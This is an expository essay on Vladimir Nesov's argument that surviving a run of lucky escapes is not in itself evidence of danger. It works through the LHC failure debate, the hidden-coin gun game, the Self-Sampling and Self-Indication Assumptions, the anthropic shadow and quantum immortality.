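# Vladimir Nesov's "No Anthropic Evidence": does one's own existence count as evidence?

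## The view Nesov opposed: repeated lucky escapes as evidence of danger

Anthropic reasoning is the part of probability theory and philosophy that deals with evidence a person could have gathered only by being alive to gather it. "Anthropic evidence" is the support that a hypothesis supposedly gains from the fact that one exists, or has survived, to observe anything. Vladimir Nesov (2012) published the short essay *No Anthropic Evidence* on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and decision-making. In it, he argued against a conclusion that many people find natural, that a long run of lucky escapes is a sign of danger.

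Suppose physicists build a particle accelerator, and there is a tiny chance that its first full-power run would instantly destroy the Earth. On the day of the run, a magnet fails. They repair it, and at the next attempt the power goes out. A third attempt fails for a third reason, and nobody can find a common cause. If the machine were deadly and had worked, nobody would be left to think about it. Do the breakdowns therefore suggest that it is deadly? The dispute goes back to this question, which the roboticist Hans Moravec raised in the 1988 book *Mind Children*, as the risk researcher Anders Sandberg (2009) recounts in *If God hates the Higgs boson, we can build paradise on Earth*.

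### Conditioning, observers and branches

We ordinarily learn from an observation by conditioning, which means discarding the possibilities it rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. Suppose a drawer holds two coins, one ordinary and one with heads on both faces, and somebody picks one at random and tosses it. There are four equally likely outcomes, since each coin can land on either face. Seeing heads rules out only one of them, the ordinary coin landing tails. The other three now have a probability of 1/3 each, and two of them involve the double-headed coin, so its probability has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. After ten heads in a row, the odds in its favour are 1,024 to 1, because an ordinary coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing this. In general, an observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under each.

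Evidence is harder to interpret when an observation depends on there being somebody to make it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2000), in *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, compares this to fishing with a net that cannot hold fish shorter than 20 cm. An angler who catches a hundred long fish with it learns nothing about whether the lake has short ones. The need for a living observer filters data in a similar way. To account for this, Bostrom proposes the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), which says to reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers who actually exist. In one of his examples, a hundred people sit in a hundred cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell.

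SSA alone does not specify the reference class, which is the set of observers from which one imagines oneself being drawn. The class might contain every observer who ever lives, or only those in circumstances much like one's own, and the choice can change the answer a great deal. DiGiovanni (2024) explains in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* that with the narrowest class, one can rule out only worlds in which nobody makes the observation in question.

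A second rule, the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), gives a world more weight in proportion to how many observers in one's situation it contains. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, describes it as taking one's own existence as evidence. Bostrom rejects SIA, mainly because of a story about a presumptuous philosopher. In it, physicists have two equally good theories of the cosmos, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother with the experiment that would decide between them, since the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Bostrom finds this absurd and keeps SSA without SIA. From here on, "SSA" refers to that position.

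The last part of the argument is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch of reality. Each branch has a weight, its squared amplitude, which plays the role of the outcome's probability in other interpretations. This matters for SSA because SSA counts only actual observers. If many-worlds is true, the people who see the accelerator fail and the people who see it run are all actual, so one can ask what share of them sees each outcome.

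### Yudkowsky's question

In September 2008 a mechanical fault damaged the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the new particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, and repairs were expected to take two months. Some people had publicly worried that its collisions might create a black hole or a strangelet (a hypothetical lump of matter that converts whatever it touches into more of itself), or push empty space into a lower-energy state. After the fault, many commenters joked or half joked that the machine had to break, because otherwise nobody would be here to discuss it.

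Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, turned the joke into an exercise in *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?*, using a method he had taken from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. The number of heads in a row it would take to convince you that a coin is fixed shows how improbable you thought a fixed coin was to begin with. Two heads should not persuade someone who had no prior suspicion, but a hundred should raise doubts in anyone. Yudkowsky then asked how many collider failures it would take before a reader began to consider an anthropic explanation, and offered 10, 20 and 50 as possible answers. His count included the earlier cancellation of an American accelerator, the Superconducting Super Collider.

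A stranger question followed. If the collider had failed 100 times in a row, would you support keeping it powered up and trying to fire it only after an act of nuclear terrorism or a global economic crash? If a working collider kills everyone, firing it after every disaster leaves survivors mostly in branches where no disaster happened. Nesov, among the first to answer, compared the plan to shooting yourself in the head when someone steps on your foot, to lower the subjective probability of having your foot stepped on. The economist Robin Hanson also refused, because he didn't want to kill most versions of himself even if some version always lived on. Both refusals are about what to do, and they don't settle whether a hundred failures should change anyone's beliefs about the machine, which is the question that mattered for Nesov's later essay.

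Yudkowsky did not intend the post as a warning about the LHC, which he wrote took up little of his worrying time. He later explained that the risk was infinitesimal and that the failures were imaginary evidence for putting a rough number on a very small probability. A commenter on *Seq Rerun How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many*, LessWrong's 2012 revival of the post, pointed out that physicists did not regard the machine as a danger. By then the collider had been running normally for some time.

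### The case for counting the failures

Bostrom's net analogy shows why it is tempting to count one's own existence as evidence. Suppose an angler knows that the lake is full of small fish but doesn't know the size of the net's mesh. Catching a hundred long fish and no short ones would then be good evidence that the net lets short fish through. The defender of anthropic evidence reasons the same way about the collider. Physicists know roughly how often such machines break. If the collider is safe, most observers eventually see it run, and only a few live in branches where it fails repeatedly. If it is deadly, nobody survives in the branches where it ran, so all remaining observers have seen only failures. Because seeing only failures is unusual if the collider is safe and typical if it is deadly, the defender takes those failures as evidence of danger.

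Z. M. Davis illustrated this in a comment on the post, starting with odds of a billion to one against the collider destroying the world. If the collider is deadly, the probability of observing a failure is close to one, because nobody survives a success for long. If it is safe, Davis supposed, such delicate equipment fails one time in five. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds in favour of danger by five.

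Davis did the calculation in decibels, which replace multiplication with addition. The decibel value of any odds is ten times their base-ten logarithm. Even odds are 0 decibels, ten to one in favour is 10, and a billion to one against is −90. A factor of five adds 10 × log₁₀ 5, or about 7 decibels. Ninety divided by seven is a little under 13, so it takes 13 failures to make danger the likelier hypothesis. After 12, the odds are still about four to one against it, and after 13 they are slightly in favour.

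Sandberg, in the same thread, reported a figure of about 30 clear, uncorrelated mishaps, even after allowing for some chance of foul play. In the 2009 retelling, 30 unrelated failures in a row would make it more than 50% likely that something was keeping the machine from running. The gap between 13 and 30 comes almost entirely from how reliable one takes the machine to be. With the same starting odds and a failure rate of one half, each breakdown only doubles the odds, and 2 to the power of 30 is just over a billion. (Sandberg's actual estimate in 2009 that anything was going on beyond stubborn hardware was about two in a billion.)

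The starting odds are harder to defend than the arithmetic. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) pointed out that an expert's calculated probability of a catastrophe holds only if the argument behind it is sound. When that probability is one in a billion, the chance of a mistake in the argument may well be the greater concern. They concluded that the risks from the LHC were larger than the official estimates. With starting odds of a million to one, the two totals would fall to 9 and 20 failures.

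Rival explanations are a more serious problem for the calculation. A commenter called Alejandro thought a secret group of saboteurs was more likely than a deadly collider. If saboteurs would stop every run, a string of failures is just as expected with saboteurs as with a deadly collider, so no number of failures can shift the odds between the two. The same is true of a design flaw that nobody can find. The defender of anthropic evidence therefore needs a pattern that the rival explanations don't predict. One participant in the 2012 thread imagined people trying for a thousand years, understanding the machine thoroughly and succeeding with some experiments, while it always broke down before certain others. That pattern would be much harder to explain by bad engineering.

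Even with every rival explanation ruled out, the 7 decibels per failure depend on the choice of reference class, which SSA does not specify. A commenter named steven remarked that if the collider were a world-killer, one should expect to live in a world that never had the inclination to build it. Let *q* be the share of branches in which nobody builds the collider, and *f* the chance that any one attempt fails. Among all survivors, the experience of *n* failures in a row is then 1/(*q* + (1 − *q*)*f*ⁿ) times as common if the collider is deadly as it is if the collider is safe. This ratio stays below 1/*q* for any *n*. If half the branches never build a collider, even a hundred failures provide evidence of at most a factor of two, or 3 decibels. Davis's figure requires a class containing only people whose world built a collider. Another commenter, Caledonian, took roughly this view, saying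 that people in such a branch will find themselves there however improbable it is.

Yudkowsky also noticed an oddity about timing. In September 2008 the collider would not yet have produced collisions even if nothing had broken, so people would still have been alive in every branch, and the fault was equally likely whether the collider was deadly or safe. A few weeks later, a working collider would have started producing collisions, and the same fault would begin to count as evidence of danger. Yudkowsky asked whether someone could foresee this change of mind and still not be entitled to make it now. Under ordinary conditioning, anyone who is certain to raise a probability next month, whatever happens in between, should raise it today.

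Allan Crossman, who defended the anthropic reading in 2008, thought it made most sense if many-worlds is true or the universe is large enough to contain other copies of the experiment. The participant who imagined the thousand years of failure disagreed, arguing that someone who does not know which of several possibilities is real can reason about them as if all of them were. Crossman's version fits SSA better. If there is only one history and the machine failed in it, everyone alive has seen it fail, whether or not it was deadly, so there is no contrast between typical and unusual observers.

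When a commenter called simon2 pressed him, Yudkowsky identified his approach as Bostrom's, self-sampling without self-indication, and added, "I know it's wrong but I don't have any better approach to take." He also stated the assumption behind his calculation, that P(W|S) = P(W), where W is "the collider would destroy the Earth" and S is "we survive". This means that learning of one's own survival doesn't change the probability that the machine is deadly. The failures then count at full strength as evidence of danger. Simon2 and another commenter, Benja Fallenstein, rejected this equation, and Nesov's essay refers readers to their replies.

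## Nesov's argument and the objections to it

### The replies to Yudkowsky

The two commenters Nesov cites both argued that no number of failures should change anyone's estimate of the danger. One of them, simon2, argued that whatever breaks a magnet or cuts the power has no connection with what the collisions would have done, so a failure is exactly as probable if the collider is deadly as if it is safe. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds that the collider is deadly by one, which leaves them unchanged even after a hundred failures.

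A deadly collider can fail or destroy the Earth, and a safe one can fail or work. Our survival rules out a deadly collider that worked, and seeing a failure rules out a safe collider that worked. That leaves a deadly collider that failed and a safe collider that failed, in the same proportion as deadly and safe colliders at the start.

Z. M. Davis's factor of five came from comparing how often survivors would see a failure if the collider were safe and if it were deadly. simon2 accepts this comparison but thinks it covers only part of the effect of survival. People always survive a safe collider, but they survive a deadly one only when it fails, which happens one time in five on Davis's figures. Learning that we survived therefore divides the odds of danger by five, before we consider whether the machine failed. Learning that it failed multiplies them by five, which returns them to their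 original value. In decibels, Davis counted the 7 that a failure adds but not the 7 that survival subtracts. Yudkowsky also omits this subtraction by assuming that P(W|S) = P(W).

In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, simon2 also gave a short proof. Let F mean that the collider fails, with W still standing for "the collider would destroy the Earth" and S for "we survive". A failure guarantees survival, so anyone who knows F learns nothing more from S:

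P(W|F, S) = P(W|F) = P(F|W) × P(W) / P(F)

P(F|W) equals P(F) because the failure is independent of the danger, so the right-hand side reduces to P(W). Yudkowsky at first rejected the proof, partly because he misread simon2's "implies" arrow as "greater than or equal to".

Richard Hollerith objected that a failure doesn't guarantee survival, since a comet might kill everyone anyway. So simon2 added a comet to the calculation. Let *w* be the prior probability that the collider is deadly, *x* the chance that the comet spares us if the collider is safe, and *y* the chance that it spares us if the collider is deadly. The probability of danger after a failure is then *wy* / (*wy* + (1 − *w*)*x*). The collider's failure rate doesn't appear in this formula, and if the comet is equally dangerous in both cases, the probability is still *w*. The one exception, which simon2 accepted, is that failures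 would be informative if an unknown law of physics both made colliders break down and made them deadly if they ever worked, but nobody in the thread was proposing such a law.

Benja Fallenstein made the same case with a story about a prison. Guards have locked up 10,000 people without explanation. Every morning they pick nine tenths of the remaining prisoners at random and take them away. Some prisoners think these people are freed, and others think they are shot. On the fourth morning the guards take nine of the last ten, and you are alone. If the others are dead, you are the only observer left, so it is no surprise to find yourself in a cell, whereas if they are free, it is remarkable that you are the one person in 10,000 still inside. Fallenstein agreed with both statements but denied that the others are therefore probably dead. You had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the last prisoner whatever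 the guards did with the rest, so nothing you have seen is evidence of what they did.

Allan Crossman, who had defended the anthropic reading, wasn't sure. He replied that if the guards shoot people, nobody observes being taken away, or at least not for long. That is true, but it only removes observations you didn't make and doesn't change the probability of the one you did.

Robin Hanson had earlier called it straightforward to use Bayes' rule to decide when the failures pointed to a selection effect. After reading the exchange, he wrote that simon2 and Fallenstein had persuaded him. He added that he had already decided to accept SIA and that their argument gave him another reason to. Their argument is consistent with SIA because SIA favours worlds with more survivors, which adds the 7 decibels that Davis left out.

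### The game with the hidden coin

In the 2012 rerun thread, a participant suggested that if a coin lands heads a million times and you have ruled out every source of bias, you should perhaps stop tossing it, because tails might trigger a gun. *No Anthropic Evidence* describes a game with the same elements and reaches the opposite conclusion.

Someone tosses a coin, the "original coin", and hides the result. They load a gun if it lands tails and leave the gun empty if it lands heads. You then have thousands of rounds, and in each one you can toss your own coin or quit. If you toss heads, you go on to the next round. If you toss tails, the gun is triggered, and you die if it is loaded and go free if it is empty. You also go free if you survive the last round. If you quit, you have a 75% chance of being shot on the way out, whatever the original coin showed. You have tossed 1,000 heads in a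 row. Should you quit?

The argument for quitting is the same as the argument for counting the collider's failures as evidence of danger. If the gun is loaded, every survivor has seen only heads. If it is empty, nearly everyone has tossed tails and walked away. Davis's method would double the odds of a loaded gun with each heads, so the probability would reach 80% after two. Someone who is sure the gun is loaded should quit, since a 75% risk of being shot is better than tossing until tails comes up.

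Nesov starts with a single round, which has four equally likely outcomes: HH, HT, TH and TT. The first letter is the original coin and the second is yours. Seeing your coin land heads rules out HT and TT. HH and TH each go from a probability of 1/4 to 1/2, so the original coin is still as likely to be tails as heads. More rounds make no difference. One commenter pointed out that there are 2¹⁰⁰¹ equally likely sequences of the original coin and 1,000 tosses, and only two match what you have seen, one with the original coin heads and one with it tails.

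Let *p* be the probability that the gun is loaded. If you keep playing with many rounds left, you will almost certainly toss tails eventually, which kills you only if the gun is loaded, so your risk of death is very close to *p*. Quitting carries a 75% risk of death, so it is the better choice only if *p* is above 75%. After 1,000 heads *p* is still 50%, so it is better to keep tossing.

Nesov draws a general principle from the game. The fact that you might have died does not in itself change what you can conclude from what you observed while alive. You can detect a danger only if it affects the probability of what you observed.

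This leaves room for cases in which a long run of heads is evidence that the gun is loaded. Nesov mentions a loaded gun that biases your coin in a known way. Suppose the weight of the bullets makes your coin land heads 60% of the time, while with an empty gun the coin is fair. Each heads now multiplies the odds of a loaded gun by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. After seven heads in a row the probability is 78%, and after twenty it is 97%, at which point you should quit. If a loaded gun instead made heads come up only 40% of the time, each heads would multiply the odds by 0.8, and ten in a row would bring the probability below 10%. Both versions change only the link between the gun and the coin, and tails is just as deadly as in the original game.

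### The commenters' objections

Several readers thought that 1,000 heads would instead show that the coin was unfair. A fair coin does this about once in 10³⁰¹ attempts, so almost any other explanation becomes more credible, including a faulty memory. But another commenter replied that a different coin determined whether the gun was loaded. A bias towards heads in your coin is not evidence about the gun unless the two are connected. If your coin has heads on both sides, staying in the game is even safer, because you will reach the last round without triggering the gun.

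The objection has force if the bias comes from the people running the game. One commenter imagined sadists who rig the coin because they enjoy watching the player's fear at every toss. Such people might also be more likely to load the gun, or might prefer to leave it empty to prolong the game. A player with views about their psychology could then treat the heads as evidence about whether the gun is loaded. This is another case of the biased-coin exception, except that the bias comes from the hosts' motives instead of the bullets. The answer of exactly 50% therefore holds only for someone who trusts the rules completely, and few people would after 1,000 heads.

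Another commenter argued that the player's survival is strong evidence that the gun is empty. If a million people each toss a coin 1,000 times, about 500,000 will survive, and practically all of them will have had an empty gun. Nesov replied that arguing about probabilities is often pointless, so he had taken care to present the problem as a decision, and he asked which strategy was right. The commenter then realized that they had misread the problem. They had taken the observation to be the player's survival, but it was that the player had seen 1,000 heads. They redid the calculation with a million times 2¹⁰⁰⁰ players, found that about a million would see 1,000 heads, half with a loaded gun and half with an empty one, and withdrew the objection.

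The first calculation is correct for a different case, in which the player slept through the tosses and woke up alive. That player should be almost certain that the gun is empty. If someone then told the player that every toss had landed heads, the probability of a loaded gun would return to 50%. These are the two steps that cancelled in simon2's analysis of the collider.

The result can depend on the choice of reference class, which SSA leaves open. One commenter defined the class as the people who face the same problem as you. Players who have tossed tails and lived know that the gun is empty, and they have already left. Only those who have tossed nothing but heads still have a decision to make, and they are equally common whether or not the gun is loaded, so anthropic reasoning with this class agrees with Nesov. A class of all survivors, including those who have left, can give a different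 result, and a commenter who assumed many-worlds and a non-quantum original coin calculated a 4/5 probability that the gun is loaded after two heads.

The people who went home do not seem relevant. Another commenter pointed out that in the argument for quitting, dying and walking free are very different outcomes, yet both equally prevent you from being in the room with 1,000 heads behind you. If the gun instead fired a dart that put the player to sleep for a week, hardly anyone would take a run of heads as a sign that it was loaded, although the coins would behave just as before. Some commenters accepted the 50% figure but still questioned the advice to keep playing, because they doubted that a player should simply minimise the probability of death.

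### Poisoned cake and the anthropic shadow

Survival can be good evidence. In Stuart Armstrong's *Non-Poisonous Cake* (2021), you have eaten a cake that may have been poisoned. If you are still alive long after the poison would have killed you, you can conclude that the cake was harmless, even though you could never have observed the alternative. This fits Nesov's principle. Poison would have made your being alive now very unlikely, so it affects the probability of what you observed, whereas a loaded gun doesn't affect how often a coin lands heads.

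Real histories often combine the two kinds of evidence. A commenter on Nesov's essay thought that some of the coincidences that prevented nuclear war during the Cold War looked suspiciously like a gun that keeps jamming. Near misses may well be evidence of danger, since a world with careless launch procedures will have more false alarms than a world with careful ones. But an observer safe on another planet could draw the same conclusion from the same records, so the inference doesn't depend on the threat to the person making it.

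The principle also has consequences for the "anthropic shadow", a supposed bias in estimates of the worst natural and human risks. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that people underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could wipe out all observers, such as large asteroid impacts, because we can study only the past of a planet on which observers survived. In their simplest model, a catastrophe has probability P, and observers survive it with probability Q. Among histories that end with survivors, the share containing the catastrophe is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). If P and Q are both 10%, this share is about 1.1%, so survivors find the catastrophe in their past about nine times less often than it occurs.

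This is correct when P is known, but a risk estimate has to infer an unknown P from the record. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the shadow doesn't bias such estimates. Nesov's principle leads to the same conclusion. A history without the catastrophe has probability 1 − P, and a history in which it struck and people survived has probability PQ. To compare two possible values of P, we take the ratio of the probabilities they give to the history we observe, and Q doesn't affect that ratio. Suppose the risk per century is either 1% or 50%, and both are equally plausible at first. After one century without the catastrophe, the odds in favour of the lower figure are 0.99 to 0.5, which makes it 66% likely, however lethal the catastrophe would have been.

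Christopher King's *Anthropically Blind* (2023) makes the related criticism that reasoning with the anthropic shadow is reflectively inconsistent. Someone who expected to reason this way later would want to prevent it now. In the example above, a person who gives survival no weight stays at 50% after the quiet century. But suppose that before the century begins, this person has to write instructions for any survivors to follow when betting on the level of risk. The lower risk figure is correct in about two thirds of the outcomes that have survivors, so the instructions should be to bet on it at 66%.

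The anthropic shadow is easiest to defend in a universe so large that some planets have survivors whatever the level of risk. If the danger always kills everyone when it strikes, every survivor on every planet has a quiet past, whether the risk is 1% or 50%. Someone who reasons as if randomly drawn from these survivors can then learn nothing about the risk from a quiet century, which would justify Yudkowsky's equation, P(W|S) = P(W). But this defence needs a reference class that contains only survivors. Suppose the class also includes the people who lived before the danger arose, and each surviving planet has as many people afterwards as before. Survivors then make up just under half of the class if the risk is 1%, and a third if it is 50%. A quiet century therefore favours the lower risk by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 2 under ordinary conditioning.

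## What SSA and SIA say, and whether survival itself is evidence

### The disputed step

Yudkowsky and simon2 agreed on how to combine the evidence about the collider. With W again for a deadly collider, S for survival and F for a failure, simon2 wrote the rule as

P(W|F, S) = P(F|W, S) × P(W|S) / P(F|S)

and Yudkowsky accepted it. They disagreed about P(W|S), which Yudkowsky set equal to P(W). By Bayes' rule, that is correct only if P(S|W) = P(S), which means that we are as likely to survive a deadly collider as a safe one. In the discussion of a follow-up post, *Horrible LHC Inconsistency*, simon2 objected that anyone who believes this has no reason to care about deadly threats at all. The reply was that the probabilities in an anthropic argument need not be the ones we use to make decisions. That avoids the contradiction, but then a high anthropic probability of danger is not in itself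 a reason to switch off the machine.

Nesov's answer also depends on this step. Suppose you are the player who sleeps through the tosses, and a machine makes up to ten of them, stopping at the first tails. If the gun is empty, you are certain to wake up. If it is loaded, you wake up only if all ten tosses land heads, which has a probability of 1/1,024. Waking up therefore lowers the probability of a loaded gun from 1/2 to 1/1,025. You then learn that all ten tosses were heads. This was certain if you survived a loaded gun, but had a probability of only 1/1,024 if the gun was empty, so the probability of a loaded gun returns to 1/2. Someone who doesn't update on waking up, as Yudkowsky's equation requires, ends up at 1,024/1,025, or 99.9%. Nesov never separates the two steps, because conditioning on the heads does both at once.

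Yudkowsky skipped it because whether the collider is deadly depends on the laws of physics, which are presumably the same in every branch, so either all the branches have a deadly collider or none do. He conceded to simon2 that if universes with deadly colliders and universes with safe ones existed side by side, a string of failures would not help anyone tell which kind they were in. Another participant, Nick Tarleton, likewise thought that simon2's argument worked only if the laws varied between branches.

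### The two rules applied to the game

Nesov's game reproduces this situation if a digit of pi that nobody has looked up decides whether the gun is loaded, and the player tosses a quantum coin. If many-worlds is true, the gun is loaded in every branch or in none, while the tosses differ between branches.

A formula from Neal covers both rules. For each hypothesis, let D be the number of observers who have your evidence and C the number in the reference class. Under SSA, we multiply the prior probability of the hypothesis by D/C. Under SIA, we also multiply by C, so C cancels and leaves D. When the observers live in different branches, we can weight each observer by the weight of their branch.

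After *n* heads, the branches in which you have seen only heads have a total weight of 2⁻ⁿ, whether or not the gun is loaded. D is therefore the same in both cases, and SIA gives 1/2 however long the run. SSA depends on C as well. Suppose the reference class contains every player who is still alive, including those who tossed tails and went home. With an empty gun, the player is alive in every branch, so C is 1 and D/C is 2⁻ⁿ. With a loaded gun, the player is alive only in the branch with all heads, so C is 2⁻ⁿ and D/C is 1. The probability that the gun is loaded is then

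1 / (1 + 2⁻ⁿ)

which is 2/3 after one heads and 4/5 after two. Quitting is better once the probability exceeds 75%, so this player quits after the second heads.

The commenter on Nesov's essay who arrived at 4/5 explained it with slips of paper. You write HH on two slips, and HT, TH and TT on one each. You put one HH slip aside, and someone tosses a coin. If it lands tails, you get the slip you put aside. If it lands heads, you draw one of the other four. You unfold your slip and read HH. This was certain if the coin landed tails and had a one in four chance if it landed heads, so the probability of tails is 4/5.

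The arithmetic is right, but the pile with a single slip leaves out the three in four players who die within two tosses when the gun is loaded. If we add three blank slips for them, the chance of drawing HH is one in four for either pile, and the answer is 1/2. Counting the dead as members of the reference class also gives 1/2, because C is then 1 whether or not the gun is loaded.

SSA also gives 1/2 if there is only one history. The single player is then the whole class of living players, so D/C is 1 with either gun. A history with a loaded gun and *n* heads is as probable as one with an empty gun and *n* heads. SSA gives 1/2 again if a quantum coin decides whether the gun is loaded, because both kinds of branch then exist and contain equal numbers of players who have seen *n* heads. The commenter with the slips accepted both results and thought the run of heads was evidence only in the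 mixed case.

*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* gives a general rule: SSA and SIA disagree only when the possibilities that remain after the observation have different populations. Its example is a universe with one inhabited world, where a cold war has either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction. A billion people live before the war and, if humanity survives, another billion live after it. Someone living after the war who initially thought the two risks equally likely should now favour the lower one by 90 to 1, because the chance of survival was 90% under the lower risk and 1% under the higher. SSA and SIA agree on this because the total population is two billion under either risk if humanity survives. So even an SSA reasoner treats survival as evidence when there is only one inhabited world.

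People who were never in danger also affect the result. Neal tests anthropic rules by imagining companions who share all of your evidence and so should agree with you. Suppose a guard in the room watches every toss and cannot be shot. If the player's reference class contains only living players and the guard's contains only guards, then after two heads the player gives a probability of 4/5 that the gun is loaded and the guard gives 1/2, although they have watched the same coin. Neal shows that under SSA, companions can rely on agreeing only if they use the same reference class and it includes them both. With that class, C is 2 if the gun is empty and 1 + 2⁻ⁿ if it is loaded, so the odds that it is loaded never reach 2 to 1. A single guard keeps an SSA reasoner playing to the end, and with nine guards the probability stays below 53%. A collider that destroyed the Earth would leave no bystanders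 here, so the argument for counting its failures is harder to weaken in this way, unless the class includes observers on other planets.

### Whether existence can be evidence

Some people reject the cancellation because they think being alive can never be evidence. One argument for this relies on the principle that if seeing something would raise a probability, failing to see it must lower that probability. Since nobody can notice their own non-existence, the argument goes, we can't learn anything from existing.

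But the principle concerns what might have happened, and it doesn't require you to be present in every case. Thomas compares Jack, who lives on Earth, with Jill, who lives on Mars. Volcanic eruptions could have ended life on Earth before Jack was born, but they could not have affected Mars. Jill, unlike Jack, might therefore have found a dead Earth. If they study the same geological record, the only relevant difference in what they know is that one knows "I am Jack" and the other "I am Jill". Thomas sees no reason why that should affect their estimates of how often volcanoes erupt, so if Earth's survival is evidence for Jill, it is evidence for Jack too.

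A second comparison from Thomas helps explain why people think otherwise. Suppose a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has ever had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher would have found living centenarians whether or not the diet works. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had lived to 100, that would be good evidence for it. Yudkowsky's equation fits the first study, where the researcher was bound to find survivors. If many-worlds is true, some branch is bound to contain survivors of the collider, and the question is whether that puts us in the same position as the centenarians.

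Katja Grace, in *Your existence is informative*, argues that learning "I am alive" is different from learning "someone is alive". In her example, each of two planets may or may not have life. Suppose the four combinations are equally likely. If you learn that at least one planet has life, you rule out only the combination with no life, so the probability that both have it is 1/3. If you learn that this planet has life, you also rule out the combination in which only the other one does, so the probability is 1/2. Grace considers defining "this planet" so that it always refers to one with life, which would make the two pieces of evidence the same, but you would then no longer know whether you were on "this planet".

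In the quantum coin game, some version of the player always survives, so "someone survived" is not evidence about the gun. But "I survived" is evidence that the gun is empty, if I could have been in one of the branches where the player died. Grace's argument supports simon2 on the disputed step without relying on SIA, which she does not defend in the essay.

### What each rule costs

Defenders of SIA go further than Grace and so face the problem of Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher, who is confident at trillion-to-one odds that the theory with more observers is true. Neal adds that hardly any experiment could change this philosopher's mind, because the chance that the experimenters made a mistake or cheated is far greater than one in a trillion.

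SSA can produce equally extreme confidence. Suppose someone tosses a coin and creates one person in a red jacket if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they create the person in the red jacket and a million others in blue jackets. When you wake up in the dark, SIA makes you about a million to one sure of tails, while SSA leaves you at even odds. If the lights come on and you see that your jacket is red, SIA gives even odds, and SSA makes you about a million to one sure of heads.

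The same pattern produces the doomsday argument, which Ćirković explains with two urns in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* One holds ten numbered balls and the other a million. If you draw a 7 from one of them, that urn is 99.999% likely to be the one with ten balls. Similarly, you are roughly the sixty-billionth human, which under SSA is far more likely if there will only ever be 100 billion humans than if there will be 10¹⁸. SSA therefore makes early extinction look much more probable than the ordinary evidence does.

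Ćirković also discusses one of Bostrom's stranger cases, in which a world government tries to prevent gamma-ray bursts from striking human settlements. Astronomers put the chance of each burst at 90%. The government resolves that if a burst comes, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the number of humans who will ever live. For a single burst and a factor of 1,000, SSA lowers the probability of the burst from 90% to under 1%, because people living before it would be very unusual members of such a large population. The government seems to have protected everyone just by making a plan.

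This result resembles the argument for quitting Nesov's game, because in both cases the number of people who exist after an event changes the event's estimated probability. Ken Olum, to whom Ćirković is replying, argues that SIA has the advantage of keeping an event's probability independent of its consequences. Under SIA, the burst's probability stays at 90% and the gun's at 1/2. Ćirković, who co-wrote the original paper on the anthropic shadow, is not persuaded. He considers SIA ad hoc, and he thinks even influence from the future on the past would be acceptable as long as nobody could use it to create a contradiction.

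You can agree with Nesov without accepting the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion. SIA produces extreme confidence only when one theory implies many more people with your evidence than another, and in Nesov's game that number is the same whether the gun is loaded or empty. SSA also gives a probability of 1/2 if the reference class includes the dead.

### Neal's alternative

Neal wants to do without SSA, SIA and reference classes. He proposes "full non-indexical conditioning", which means conditioning on the fact that somebody with all your memories exists, but not on the fact that this person is you.

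For example, suppose you take part in an experiment with between 1 and 20 subjects, where every number is equally likely. Each subject tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that some subject got this sequence, the probability that there are 20 subjects is 6.9%, and the probability that you are the only one is 0.9%. But you also know that a subject with your age, hair colour, old school, taste in food and many other traits got this sequence. Such a person is so rare that the chance of finding one among the subjects is almost exactly proportional to the number of subjects. Conditioning on everything you know therefore changes the two probabilities to 9.5% and 0.5%, the same as under SIA.

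In a single history, Neal's method gives the same answer as Nesov for the game. The chance that somebody exists with all of your memories, including the run of heads, is the same whether the gun is loaded or empty, so the probability that it is loaded stays at 1/2. It also stays at 1/2 in many-worlds, because somebody in some branch has those memories whichever gun it is. But in many-worlds the method gives the wrong answer for the player who sleeps through ten tosses and wakes up alive. Some branch is certain to contain a player who wakes up, so the probability of a loaded gun stays at 1/2 when it should fall to 1/1,025. Survival would then be uninformative, as Yudkowsky holds, but the ten heads would be uninformative too.

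Neal mostly avoids this problem by considering only universes too small to be likely to contain two people with exactly the same memories. Grace, who criticizes his method by name, doesn't think that is enough. In a very large universe, somebody will measure the temperature of a liquid as 15 degrees by mistake, whatever the true temperature is. If all you learn from your own thermometer is that someone got this reading, you have learned almost nothing about the true temperature. You can make the observation rarer by adding that the table was blue chipboard, but she finds it implausible that the colour of a table should affect what you can learn from a thermometer. A still larger universe would also contain that observation.

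### Quantum immortality

The most direct defence of Yudkowsky's equation comes from quantum immortality, the idea that if many-worlds is true, you should always expect to find yourself alive. In a game of Russian roulette decided by a quantum event, the player always survives in some branch and has no experience of being dead in the others. The physicist Max Tegmark accepts some version of this. Sean Carroll, David Papineau and David Wallace, who also take many-worlds seriously, reject it. Papineau argues, much as Grace does, that survivors learn that they themselves survived, which is no more likely in many-worlds than in a single history.

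A recent preprint, *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, challenges this argument. When you measure a particle's spin and get "up", you learn something, because you could have found yourself in the branch where it was "down". If one outcome kills you instantly, you could not have experienced anything in that branch, so learning that you are the survivor is like learning that the survivor is the survivor. You could have been the one who died only if there were a fact about who you are beyond all the physical and psychological facts, and Carroll and Wallace want a theory with no such facts. The preprint also points out that all three critics are sympathetic to a similar argument that we should not be surprised to find physical constants that permit life, because nobody exists to observe constants that don't.

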